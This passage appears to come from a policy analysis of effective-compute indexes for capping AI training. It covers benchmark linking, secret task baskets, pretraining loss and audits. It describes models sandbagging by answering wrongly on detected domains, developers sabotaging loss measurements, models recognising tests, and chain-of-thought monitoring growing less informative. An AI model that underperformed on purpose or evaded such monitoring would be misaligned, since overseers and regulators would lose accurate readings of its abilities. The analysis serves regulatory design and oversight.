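The link can also be indirect. Epoch AI now fits its index to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. When a model has scores on both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch counts only the newer one, so the two versions are linked through models' results on other benchmarks.

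Suppose one model links the old and new baskets. Its true ability is 2.50, but its scores on the old basket put it at 2.43 because its developer has steered away from that basket. The new basket has a slope of 4 and different tasks, on which the developer hasn't held the model back. The model scores 40%, so its ability is 0.10 below the new basket's difficulty. A year later, an honest developer's model scores 69%, so its ability is 0.20 above that difficulty.

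| | True value | Value the keeper infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of the linking model | 2.50 | 2.43 |
| Difficulty of the new basket | 2.60 | 2.53 |
| Ability of the honest model a year later | 2.80 | 2.73 |

The new basket is harder than it looks, so every model that takes it appears weaker than it is. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of the return to compute, an error of 0.07 makes the multiplier too low by a factor of about 1.5. The multiplier stays too low for as long as the keeper uses that link, even if nobody steers again.

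If the developer had held the model back equally on both baskets, the errors would have cancelled and the keeper would have estimated the new basket's difficulty correctly. If it had held the model back only on the new basket, that basket would have looked too hard and later caps would have been too low. So a developer gains most when its model is weak on the old tasks and strong on the new ones at the changeover. It may not need to plan this, because years of steering away from a known basket will produce the same pattern when fresh tasks arrive.

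Linking also makes steering easier. A developer has to fall further behind every year to widen the error on a fixed basket, but with a yearly changeover, falling behind by 0.07 each time is enough, because each link carries forward the errors of the previous ones. After three changeovers, the cap would be 3.4 times too high.

Using more linking models reduces the error per changeover, which falls to about 8% with five models from different developers, only one of which steers. Running the base-year models on every new basket would be better still, because it removes the need for a chain of links. The keeper would have to secure copies of those models at the start, because companies withdraw old models.

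This works only while the old models can do some of the new tasks. GPT-4, with an ability of 1.60, should score about 2% on the basket in the example. If the basket had 100 questions, getting three right instead of one would change the estimated compute saving more than fivefold. The best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out in March 2026, so there was then almost no information for linking it to anything. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, on which few models do well. This would make later models look too strong and so push the cap down.

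### Contesting a cap set by secret tasks

A developer whose cap has just fallen by two-thirds will want to know whether the test was sound, and FrontierMath shows that the question is reasonable. Epoch AI had expert mathematicians review every problem, and a second review of a random sample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after a human review, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of them. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, and only 12 of the remaining 338 are public. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar.

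Errors that affect every model about equally do little harm to a ranking, but they can seriously distort an index, depending on how the keeper corrects them. Suppose 42% of a basket's problems have wrong answer keys, so a model that can solve 60% of the problems scores only 35%. Once the keeper fixes the keys, the same model scores 60%. If the keeper left the base-year models' old scores in place, the correction alone would look like a 4.6-fold efficiency gain on a benchmark with a slope of 4, and a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 2.2 × 10^24. Epoch AI avoids this mistake in its own index by scaling up scores on the old version to account for the known error rate. A developer that couldn't see the tasks couldn't tell whether an index keeper had done the same.

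Rotation lets whoever chooses the new tasks move the cap. In the earlier example, where methods improved twofold in ten domains and 4.5-fold in the other ten, a keeper free to pick any five domains could publish a multiplier of 2 or 4.5, even if every test were accurate. The cap would be 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP with a multiplier of 2 and 2.2 × 10^24 with a multiplier of 4.5. The keeper could also choose when to rotate, as Argentina's ministers did with INDEC's new price basket.

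### Drawing the basket after the models are finished

The keeper could reduce several of these problems by drawing the basket in a public lottery after developers have handed over their models. Before the test, the keeper would write tasks in all 20 domains and publish a digital fingerprint of the whole pool, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a task. Developers would then submit finished models, and the lottery would choose five domains. Nobody could leak the choice before the draw because nobody would know it. The keeper could no longer pick convenient domains, though it would still decide what went into the pool.

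In Ederer and colleagues' model, it makes no difference whether the employer commits to the coin toss in advance or randomises while the worker is choosing how to work. An employer who picks the formula after seeing the results does at least as well, because the worker expects to lose by neglecting either task. An index keeper could copy this by choosing the domains in which progress had been fastest. But this works only if the keeper wants to catch steering, and a keeper under political pressure could choose the slowest domains instead. A lottery guards against this but deters steering slightly less.

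Publishing the tasks after the test would let developers contest the results by looking for wrong answer keys, rerunning their own models and checking the fingerprint. Any correction would come too late for that year, since a developer can't go back and use compute it was denied, and a regulator can't undo a training run it wrongly allowed. Publication also uses up tasks. Five domains with 100 tasks each would need 500 new tasks a year, more than the whole of FrontierMath. Letting experts nominated by the developers inspect the tasks in confidence would use fewer tasks, but more people would be able to leak them.

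Under a treaty, several states could share custody of the tasks. If five states each wrote a fifth of the tasks in every domain and held them until the lottery, no single official could leak the whole pool, as somebody at INDEC could have leaked the confidential list of shops. But a state that wanted a high cap could write tasks on which models don't improve, perhaps because base-year models already solve them all. If those tasks carried a fifth of the weight, a threefold improvement on the rest would give a reading of 3^(4/5), or 2.4. If two states wrote half each, one of them could bring the reading down to 1.7. The states would therefore have to check each other's tasks before the test, which would expose the tasks to more people.

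### Steering across the whole pool

Secrecy, rotation and lotteries work only if a developer would lose too much by holding down its scores on everything the keeper might test. The developer will usually know the possible domains, because a law that limits AI training has to specify which abilities it is meant to limit.

The ARC tests show how much a developer can do with knowledge of the domain alone, although developers there were aiming for high scores. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that a company can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning, millions of times over. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used ARC's code for translating numbers into colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The Decoder's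 *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 for the third version's format once it was public, though there is no evidence that it used the actual tasks. On a different private test of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

Training on a whole domain can raise a score on hidden tasks, and leaving the domain out can lower it. How many domains a developer would hold down depends on the mix in the pool. Suppose that 16 of the 20 domains are subjects few customers care about, which would cost $10 million each to hold down, and the other four would cost $200 million each. With a secret basket, holding down a domain is worth $25 million on average, so the developer holds down the 16 cheap ones and spoils 80% of the index on average. If only four of the 20 domains were cheap, it would spoil 20% on average.

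In this example, secrecy makes no difference to the average reading with either pool. If the keeper announced the five domains, the developer would hold down the ones that were cheap to neglect, and the average damage would be the same. Secrecy improves the average reading only if some domains cost between $25 million and $100 million to neglect, or if a developer lacks the money or staff to hold down more than a few domains, as in the example with four. Otherwise, the keeper would gain more from filling the pool with tasks that customers pay for.

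Sandbagging is a harder case because it can require almost no resources per domain. A model can give wrong answers whenever it detects a chemistry question, without advance information about the basket, because the question reveals the domain. Choosing the basket by lottery after submission doesn't help either, because the model can sandbag question by question.

*ARC-AGI-3* recommends that private tasks differ in kind from anything the test's designers have published. An index keeper could follow this advice by announcing that it will measure hacking but not what form the tasks will take. A developer could still neglect hacking as a whole, which would make its models weaker at programming, but it would struggle to neglect only the kind of task the keeper uses. But nobody outside could judge beforehand whether an unfamiliar kind of task measures hacking at all, and developers would dispute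 both the answers and the choice of test.

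## Text-prediction loss in place of a task basket

An index keeper could drop the task basket and compare models by pretraining loss, a base model's average error in predicting text outside its training data. This would avoid disputes over questions and answer keys. The efficiency multiplier would then measure how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given loss than in the base year.

Leading developers have usually kept their text-prediction losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures and proposed that developers agree on limits tied to them. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published its figures and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit.

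### Loss, perplexity and tokens

A language model reads text as tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages them:

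loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Suppose a model is predicting the sentence "I really like chocolate" one token at a time. After "I", it gives "really" a probability of 1/4, then gives "like" 1/2 and "chocolate" 1/8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 here, so the model was on average as unsure as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens.

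The result depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the same three words the same overall probability, 1/64, but its tokeniser cuts them into six pieces. It predicts the text equally well, yet its loss is ln 64 ÷ 6, or 0.69, and its perplexity is 2. The remedy is to divide by the number of bytes, the units in which computers store text, because that number is the same for every tokeniser:

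bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the whole text) ÷ number of bytes

The three words and the spaces before them take up 22 bytes, so both models score 6 ÷ 22, or 0.27.

David Manheim, who helped classify the variants of Goodhart's law, raised this problem on the day of OpenAI's announcement in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a common limit on the raw figure would affect Anthropic's models sooner. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this difference was not hard.

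Even after adjusting for tokenisers, a model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Anthropic's Claude 1, from March 2023, has a published loss of 0.313, lower than the 0.761 published for OpenAI's far stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. An index keeper would have to score every model on the same text.

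### Pachocki's proposal

Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a program to predict a very large body of text. Benchmarks keep going out of date. Today's tests would reveal almost nothing about GPT-2 and GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4, models were scoring close to full marks on the tests from that earlier period. Text-prediction loss gives a usable number for all of these models.

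A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), lists the figures, which OpenAI measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. These are most of the figures.

| Date | Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
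| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unreleased model | 0.732 |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-running research and investment in computing power.

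*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, welcomes the figures but reports two doubts about them. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI also changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into fewer tokens, the table understates the improvement between those two models.

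Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would get from its unreleased model to the top of that range in about two and a half months. He wants developers to share standards for evaluating such models by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone.

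Pachocki's earlier essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) explains why monitoring might fall behind. OpenAI checks its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. As pretraining improves, models can do more without writing any reasoning, so this check catches less. Loss is therefore directly connected to the danger he has in mind, which a set of exam scores would not be. But 日本時事新聞 notes that the proposal doesn't specify a value for the limit, a penalty or who would verify the measurements.

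*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of text-prediction loss that Pachocki admits. Loss is hard to compare across companies, it isn't tied to tests that anyone could act on, it misses progress outside pretraining, and it has an unknown floor. The floor exists because even a perfect model could not predict some text. If the floor is 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the error that developers could still remove. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes 13%. Equal reductions in loss may therefore not produce equal gains in ability. Larsen and colleagues consider the comparison problem minor because a third party could easily assemble a shared dataset.

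### From a limit on loss to an index

The proposed limit would restrict capability by forbidding any model with a loss below some value, regardless of how much compute went into it. An effective-compute index would use loss only to adjust a cap on compute.

A developer benefits under both the limit and the index when its models appear to predict text badly, so arguments about gaming the limit mostly apply to the index too. The incentive is stronger under the limit, because a developer that inflates its model's loss gets permission for that model and doesn't share the benefit with rivals.

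The published figures are not enough to calculate a multiplier. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which an index keeper would need. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but that could mean either that its methods did not improve or that it kept finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute.

The fullest account of Anthropic's limited disclosures about its compute, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single training run. If he is right, a fixed cap at 10^26 would restrain almost nobody, which is the problem an index is meant to solve. Kaplan also considers loss a much better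 guide to a model's ability than training compute.

An index built on loss would be sensitive to small errors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten times the compute lowers loss by 0.04 when methods stay the same. To make a threefold gain look twofold, a developer would have to raise its measured loss by

0.04 × log₁₀(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.007

which is less than 1% of GPT-6.2 Astra's figure.

### Making a model look like a worse predictor

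Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Manheim's post, argued that a developer could surely raise perplexity while doing only trivial harm to the abilities it cares about. Manheim replied that the perplexity of a base model is harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agreed that a developer could easily game it by sabotaging the model's predictions on a particular dataset. This concession matters more for an index than his main claim does, because a developer who wants a looser cap has a reason to sabotage those predictions.

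Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is extremely capable but gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so that a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. A developer could spoil an index with a subtler version of this. Suppose one token in a thousand is of a kind that customers rarely need, and a developer trains its model to give those tokens a probability of one in a billion instead of one in ten. Each such token adds ln(10^8), or 18.4, to the total loss, so the average loss per token rises by 0.018. On the same assumption about compute, that would divide the measured multiplier by 2.9 and hide almost all of a threefold gain.

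The keeper could limit how much any one token adds to the total. With a maximum of 5 per token, the same trick would raise the average by only 0.003. But the score would then no longer measure how well the model compresses text, which Pachocki links to intelligence.

Larsen and colleagues think egregious gaming would probably be discovered, particularly if technical auditors read the training code and data and trained the model a little further to recover what the developer had obscured. They worry more that nobody may be able to say what counts as gaming. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, instead of predicting the next token. It might also switch to an odd tokeniser or train on data that worsens the loss in a way that is hard to undo. A company could have good engineering reasons for any of these changes.

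Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an "excellent research tool" but lists three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that developers can worsen it at almost no cost. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's examples:

- Developers normally shrink the size of the model's learning steps towards the end of pretraining, and could alter how they do so.
- They could add a second training objective alongside prediction, or adopt a method such as text diffusion, which doesn't train on next-token error at all.
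- They could leave the test text in a format that differs from what the model saw in training.

Kaplan says a developer could do all this without weakening the finished model, because neither customers nor the developer's own staff value low loss for its own sake. By contrast, the developer could lower a general capability score only by making its product worse or lying about the result, and a lie would be easier for auditors to detect.

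The second half of that comparison is too favourable to capability scores. A developer can lower a score based mainly on exams by skipping test preparation, which sacrifices little and requires no lying. Kaplan's argument works best for a basket of long software and office tasks that customers pay for. Manheim could therefore be right that most measures are easier to game than loss, even if Kaplan is right that a good basket is harder to game. Both argue from examples, and an experiment is still needed to confirm that a developer can worsen a leading model's loss without much sacrifice.

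### What loss leaves out

Kaplan's first drawback is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. The main stage after pretraining is reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code or behaving well. The next table combines OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

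| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same effect on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

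Loss does better on more recent models. Kaplan's data give the loss and capability score of seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. This is weaker support than it seems, because Anthropic was presumably improving both stages of training over those months, so loss and scores would have improved together whether or not one depended on the other. The amount that scores rise for a given drop in loss also seems to vary. METR, which employs Cotra and Denain, found that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up as much in 2026 as improvement in its loss.

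Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much progress happens with loss held constant. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted the equation

capability score = a + b × loss + c × release date

after adjusting the losses for differences between tokenisers. The coefficient c is the yearly gain among models with equal loss, and it came to 6.9 points on the Epoch index, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. Models with a fixed loss were therefore improving 52% as fast as that frontier, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

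The equation fitted well (R² = 0.90), and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text or miscellaneous data instead of code. This partly answers Ord's criticism that OpenAI's curve might fall mainly because newer models train on more code. If the estimate also holds for leading closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since developers under such a limit would put more effort into the later stages of training.

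OpenAI's figures suggest that scores can rise much faster at fixed loss. In the eleven months between the releases of GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. That is 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's rate. However, this period includes the arrival of reasoning models, which may have been an unusual jump, and Anthropic's version of the index may use a slightly different scale.

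An index built on loss would therefore be wrong even if every developer were honest. Suppose methods improve threefold a year and half of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes after pretraining. The keeper would measure a yearly multiplier of √3, or 1.73. After three years the cap would have fallen 5.2-fold instead of 27-fold, so it would be 5.2 times too high. This error is larger than in the earlier example of steering, where developers made threefold gains look twofold. The keeper could correct for it by estimating the gains after pretraining separately, but would need a task basket to do so.

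The remaining drawback Kaplan raises is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning. They could take a smaller, cheaper base model and train it much harder afterwards, or even add ordinary text prediction to the later stage, after the official measurement. Kaplan thinks this would be less safe, because a developer that rewards the wrong thing in one of its thousands of practice environments can teach a model bad behaviour. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan describes this evidence as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

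A compute cap would restrain this shift better than a limit on loss, provided FLOP spent on reinforcement learning count towards the cap. The developer would still have a reason to favour the later stage, because improvements there wouldn't lower next year's cap.

### Choosing between loss and tasks

| | Pretraining loss | Task basket |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a poor reading | Probably very low if only the number gets worse | Low for exams, probably high for work that customers pay for |
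| Coverage | Broad, but misses gains after pretraining | Includes gains after pretraining, but only on the chosen tasks |
| Comparing developers | Needs the same text, a per-byte measure and access to base models | Needs the same tasks and testing conditions |
| Comparing years | Old models can still produce a useful score on new text | Old models may fail nearly every new task |

Text-prediction loss is broad because ordinary text covers nearly every subject, but it weights each subject by how often it comes up. Suppose hazardous biology makes up one token in a thousand of the test text, and a firm filters that subject out of its training data so thoroughly that its loss there rises by one point. The overall loss rises by 0.001, and the multiplier, on the earlier assumption about compute, falls by about 6%. In a four-task basket, similar filtering could cut the reading by more than half.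 Loss therefore changes much less when a firm drops one field, whatever its motive, but it would also barely change if a model made a dangerous improvement in that field.

The keeper could give hazardous subjects more weight by including more text about them. That would bring back the argument over what belongs in the basket and the incentive to leave those subjects out of training. Ivanov found that losses on three broad mixtures of text agreed closely, while losses on single datasets did not always agree as well, so a broad mixture is the safer choice.

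Hiding and rotating the test is much easier with text than with tasks. Nobody has to write questions or check answers, and each year's new writing and code provide material that no existing model has seen. A base-year model can score the new text too, so the keeper can compare it directly with the latest models instead of linking each basket to the next. But the keeper needs the base models themselves, or at least the probabilities they give to each token, whereas most benchmark questions need only a model's answers. Companies rarely release the base versions of their best models.

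Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability scores for finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. If an index keeper combined loss with a basket, the method would affect how easily a developer could game the index. Suppose the true multiplier is 3 on both measures. If the keeper takes their geometric mean, a developer that hides the whole gain on loss lowers the index from 3 to 1.73 without touching its basket scores. If the keeper uses the higher of the two readings, the index stays at 3 unless the developer also holds down its scores on the tasks.

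## Audits and cross-checks that could expose a false reading

An index keeper can check the basket's multiplier against evidence from outside the basket, much as Cavallo checked Argentina's official inflation figures against supermarket prices. Developers own nearly all of the outside evidence on the multiplier, so the keeper needs their cooperation or a legal right to see it.

| Evidence | What the keeper needs | What it can miss |
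|---|---|---|
| Scores on tasks outside the basket | Copies of the models, and tasks that somebody else chose | Abilities that neither set of tasks covers |
| The developer's records of compute saved by each new method | Access to internal experiments | Gains that the developer never measured separately |
| Training data and code | Inspectors on site, or a secure copy | Neglect, which may leave nothing to find |
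| Prices, usage and revenue | Sales figures by model and type of work | Abilities that only the developer's own staff use |

The developer's own records are probably the most direct check. Developers commonly test a new method by training small models with and without it. If a firm adopted four methods in a year that each cut compute by 24% in its tests, and the savings multiply, its training became about three times as efficient (1 ÷ 0.76⁴ ≈ 3). A basket reading of 2 would then need explaining. The explanation could be innocent, because two methods that fix the same weakness save less together than their separate tests imply, and a saving measured on small models can shrink at full scale. Records that engineers used to decide what to build are more trustworthy than figures prepared for the keeper.

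A small random sample of a large model's training data can show whether a subject is missing. If hazardous biology normally makes up one document in a thousand, a sample of 10,000 should contain about ten such documents. If the firm removed nothing, the chance of finding none is about 0.005%. An auditor can't tell from the sample whether a firm removed the documents to get a low reading or for safety.

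The keeper also has to know that the data and code it inspects produced the model it tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes having a verifier rerun part of a declared workload in a data centre that all sides trust, though it calls such a data centre "a tall order". The rerun would also test the declared training compute, on which every multiplier depends. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds that only three include rerunning workloads.

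Sales figures are easier to get but harder to interpret. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised eightfold rate in 2026. If an index showed efficiency gains slowing over those years, its keeper would have reason to recheck it. But revenue also grows when companies buy more chips or customers get used to the product, and Todd notes that competition from open models can hold prices below what a model is worth. It is more useful to compare two models with the same basket score. If customers pay three times as much per job for one of them, they are probably getting something the basket doesn't test.

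Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research, and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### When the basket and an outside set disagree

Suppose the basket shows that one developer's methods have improved twofold since the base year, while a set of outside tasks shows a threefold improvement. Both readings use the same figure for training compute, so an error there can't explain the difference. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the difference is 0.068 units of ability, or about seven percentage points on tests with a slope of 4.

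The keeper first has to rule out luck. A score near 50% on N questions has a standard error of 0.5 ÷ √N, if each answer counts as an independent draw. With a slope of 4, the error in ability is about the same number. The gap depends on four scores, because the keeper tests a base-year model and a new model on each set, so

standard error of the gap = √4 × 0.5 ÷ √N = 1 ÷ √N

| Questions in each set | Standard error of the gap | 95% interval for the outside multiplier divided by the basket multiplier |
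|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.5 to 4.8 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.9 to 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.04 to 2.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 1.2 to 1.9 |

With 500 questions in each set, the interval includes 1, so the two sets may agree. The keeper needs about 830 questions in each, more than twice as many as FrontierMath has. Giving both models the same questions reduces the error somewhat, because an unusually hard question then affects both.

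Waiting also makes steering easier to detect. If the developer steers every year, the gap after two years is 0.136, which is three standard errors with 500 questions. By then, though, the cap is 2.25 times too high. A keeper who checks many developers will also get false alarms. If the test wrongly flags an honest developer 5% of the time, the chance of flagging at least one of ten honest developers is 40%.

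A gap that isn't due to luck may still come from how scores are converted into compute. The threefold figure holds only if ten times the compute adds as much ability on the outside tasks as on the basket. If k, the return to compute, is 0.20 on the outside tasks instead of 0.168, the same rise in scores implies a 2.5-fold gain. If k is 0.27, the gain is twofold and the disagreement disappears. Ho and colleagues' estimates for three model families ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the keeper would have to measure k separately for each set of tasks.

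The two sets may also measure abilities that really improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress. Three showed strong evidence of a speed-up since reasoning models arrived in 2024: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed none. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training hasn't focused on that kind of work. The earlier WeirdML data also covered only about a year, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. If the basket had consisted of WeirdML and the outside set of the other three measures, the keeper would have seen a large divergence even though there was no training cap to game.

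The keeper of the index needs to know how far readings on the basket and on outside benchmarks diverge when nobody is gaming the basket. It can take results from before anyone proposed the index, split the benchmarks at random into a mock basket and a mock outside set, and calculate the ratio between the two readings for each developer. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a ratio of 1.5 occurs by chance. If it occurs in one split out of five, a ratio of 1.5 is no reason to accuse anybody.

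Comparing a developer's gap between basket and non-basket progress with its rivals' gaps removes the effect of industry-wide changes, including the ageing of the basket. A stronger test is to move tasks in and out of the basket. If a developer's progress on a task slows once the task joins the basket, and its progress on a retired task speeds up, customer demand is an unlikely explanation, especially if this happens at several changeovers and not at rivals. The test needs several years of data, and the basket's keeper must choose the tasks to move at random. It works only if developers know or can guess what is in the basket, but those that can't will also find the index harder to manipulate.

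### Training the model on the basket tasks

An auditor can check the model itself for neglect by training it briefly on new tasks of the same kind as those in the basket, then testing it on similar tasks it hasn't seen. This is a form of elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. If the score rises fast, the model already had most of what the tasks require and lacked practice.

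The keeper can use the higher score directly. Suppose that in the base year a model needed 10^25 FLOP to score 60. A new model trained with 3.33 × 10^24 FLOP scores 53, which at a slope of 4 implies a multiplier of about 2. The auditor then spends another 10^22 FLOP on training, and the score rises to 60. Reaching 60 has now taken 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP in total, so the multiplier is 3. The keeper doesn't have to show that the developer scored badly on purpose or through neglect.

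The base-year model must get the same extra training. If its score also rises by seven points, the base-year requirement for a score of 60 falls to about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the multiplier is about 2 after all. Without this step, the audit would count test preparation as progress in methods and make the cap too low for everybody.

Published experiments suggest that brief training recovers nearly all of the performance a model loses by skipping preparation. In tests by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, brief training closed more than nine tenths of the gap between old and new models.

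Missing knowledge is harder to restore. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models stayed noticeably behind the unfiltered one after further training on the hazardous field, although Maiwald and colleagues' protein models recovered easily. A slow rise therefore doesn't rule out gaming by the developer. The model may simply be weak at the task, or the developer may have left the material out and the auditor's training may have been too short to restore it.

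A fast rise also does not prove intent. A firm that moved its work into agentic coding because customers wanted it would show the same fast rise on neglected exam questions as a firm that wanted a looser cap. The audit measures how much effort the firm would have needed to raise its model's score, which is enough to set a cap. A penalty would need other evidence, such as internal messages or a change in the firm's training plans soon after the keeper announced the basket.

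The method has practical drawbacks. The auditor needs the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up), or at least permission to train it, and developers are reluctant to give either. For dangerous subjects, a successful audit produces a more dangerous model, which the auditor must then secure or destroy. The keeper must also fix the amount of extra training in advance. Too little leaves missing knowledge hidden, while a lot makes the audit measure the auditor's skill at training models as well as the developer's.

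Auditors can also look for sandbagging by reading the reasoning a model writes out during a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using another AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, which helped show that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measured capabilities weren't misleading. The reliability of such answers depends on the company's honesty, though a false written answer would give a regulator specific grounds for a penalty. If models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning, as Pachocki expects, reading it will become less informative.

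### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows how much inside access can add. According to Bot Mutiny, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on it from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen staff interviews and took no payment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data, which included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute spent in each domain, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the company's forecasts for a future model.

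METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether anybody was holding scores down, but it also tried to find out how fast the company's models are really improving, which an index keeper would want to know. Most of the team concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

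Mowshowitz reports that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up in benchmark scores from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the newer models made a lasting change of pace look more plausible than a single jump. METR could also date each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it. An index keeper who tested only public models would miss this progress until Anthropic released the models, and it might never release some of them.

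METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. This matters for an index because if total progress doubled while the contribution from added compute stayed the same, the contribution from better methods must have more than doubled. If compute and methods had each supplied half of the earlier progress, methods would now supply three times as much as before, and a threefold yearly multiplier for methods would become 3³, or 27. METR published no such figure, and the calculation assumes that the return to compute hasn't changed.

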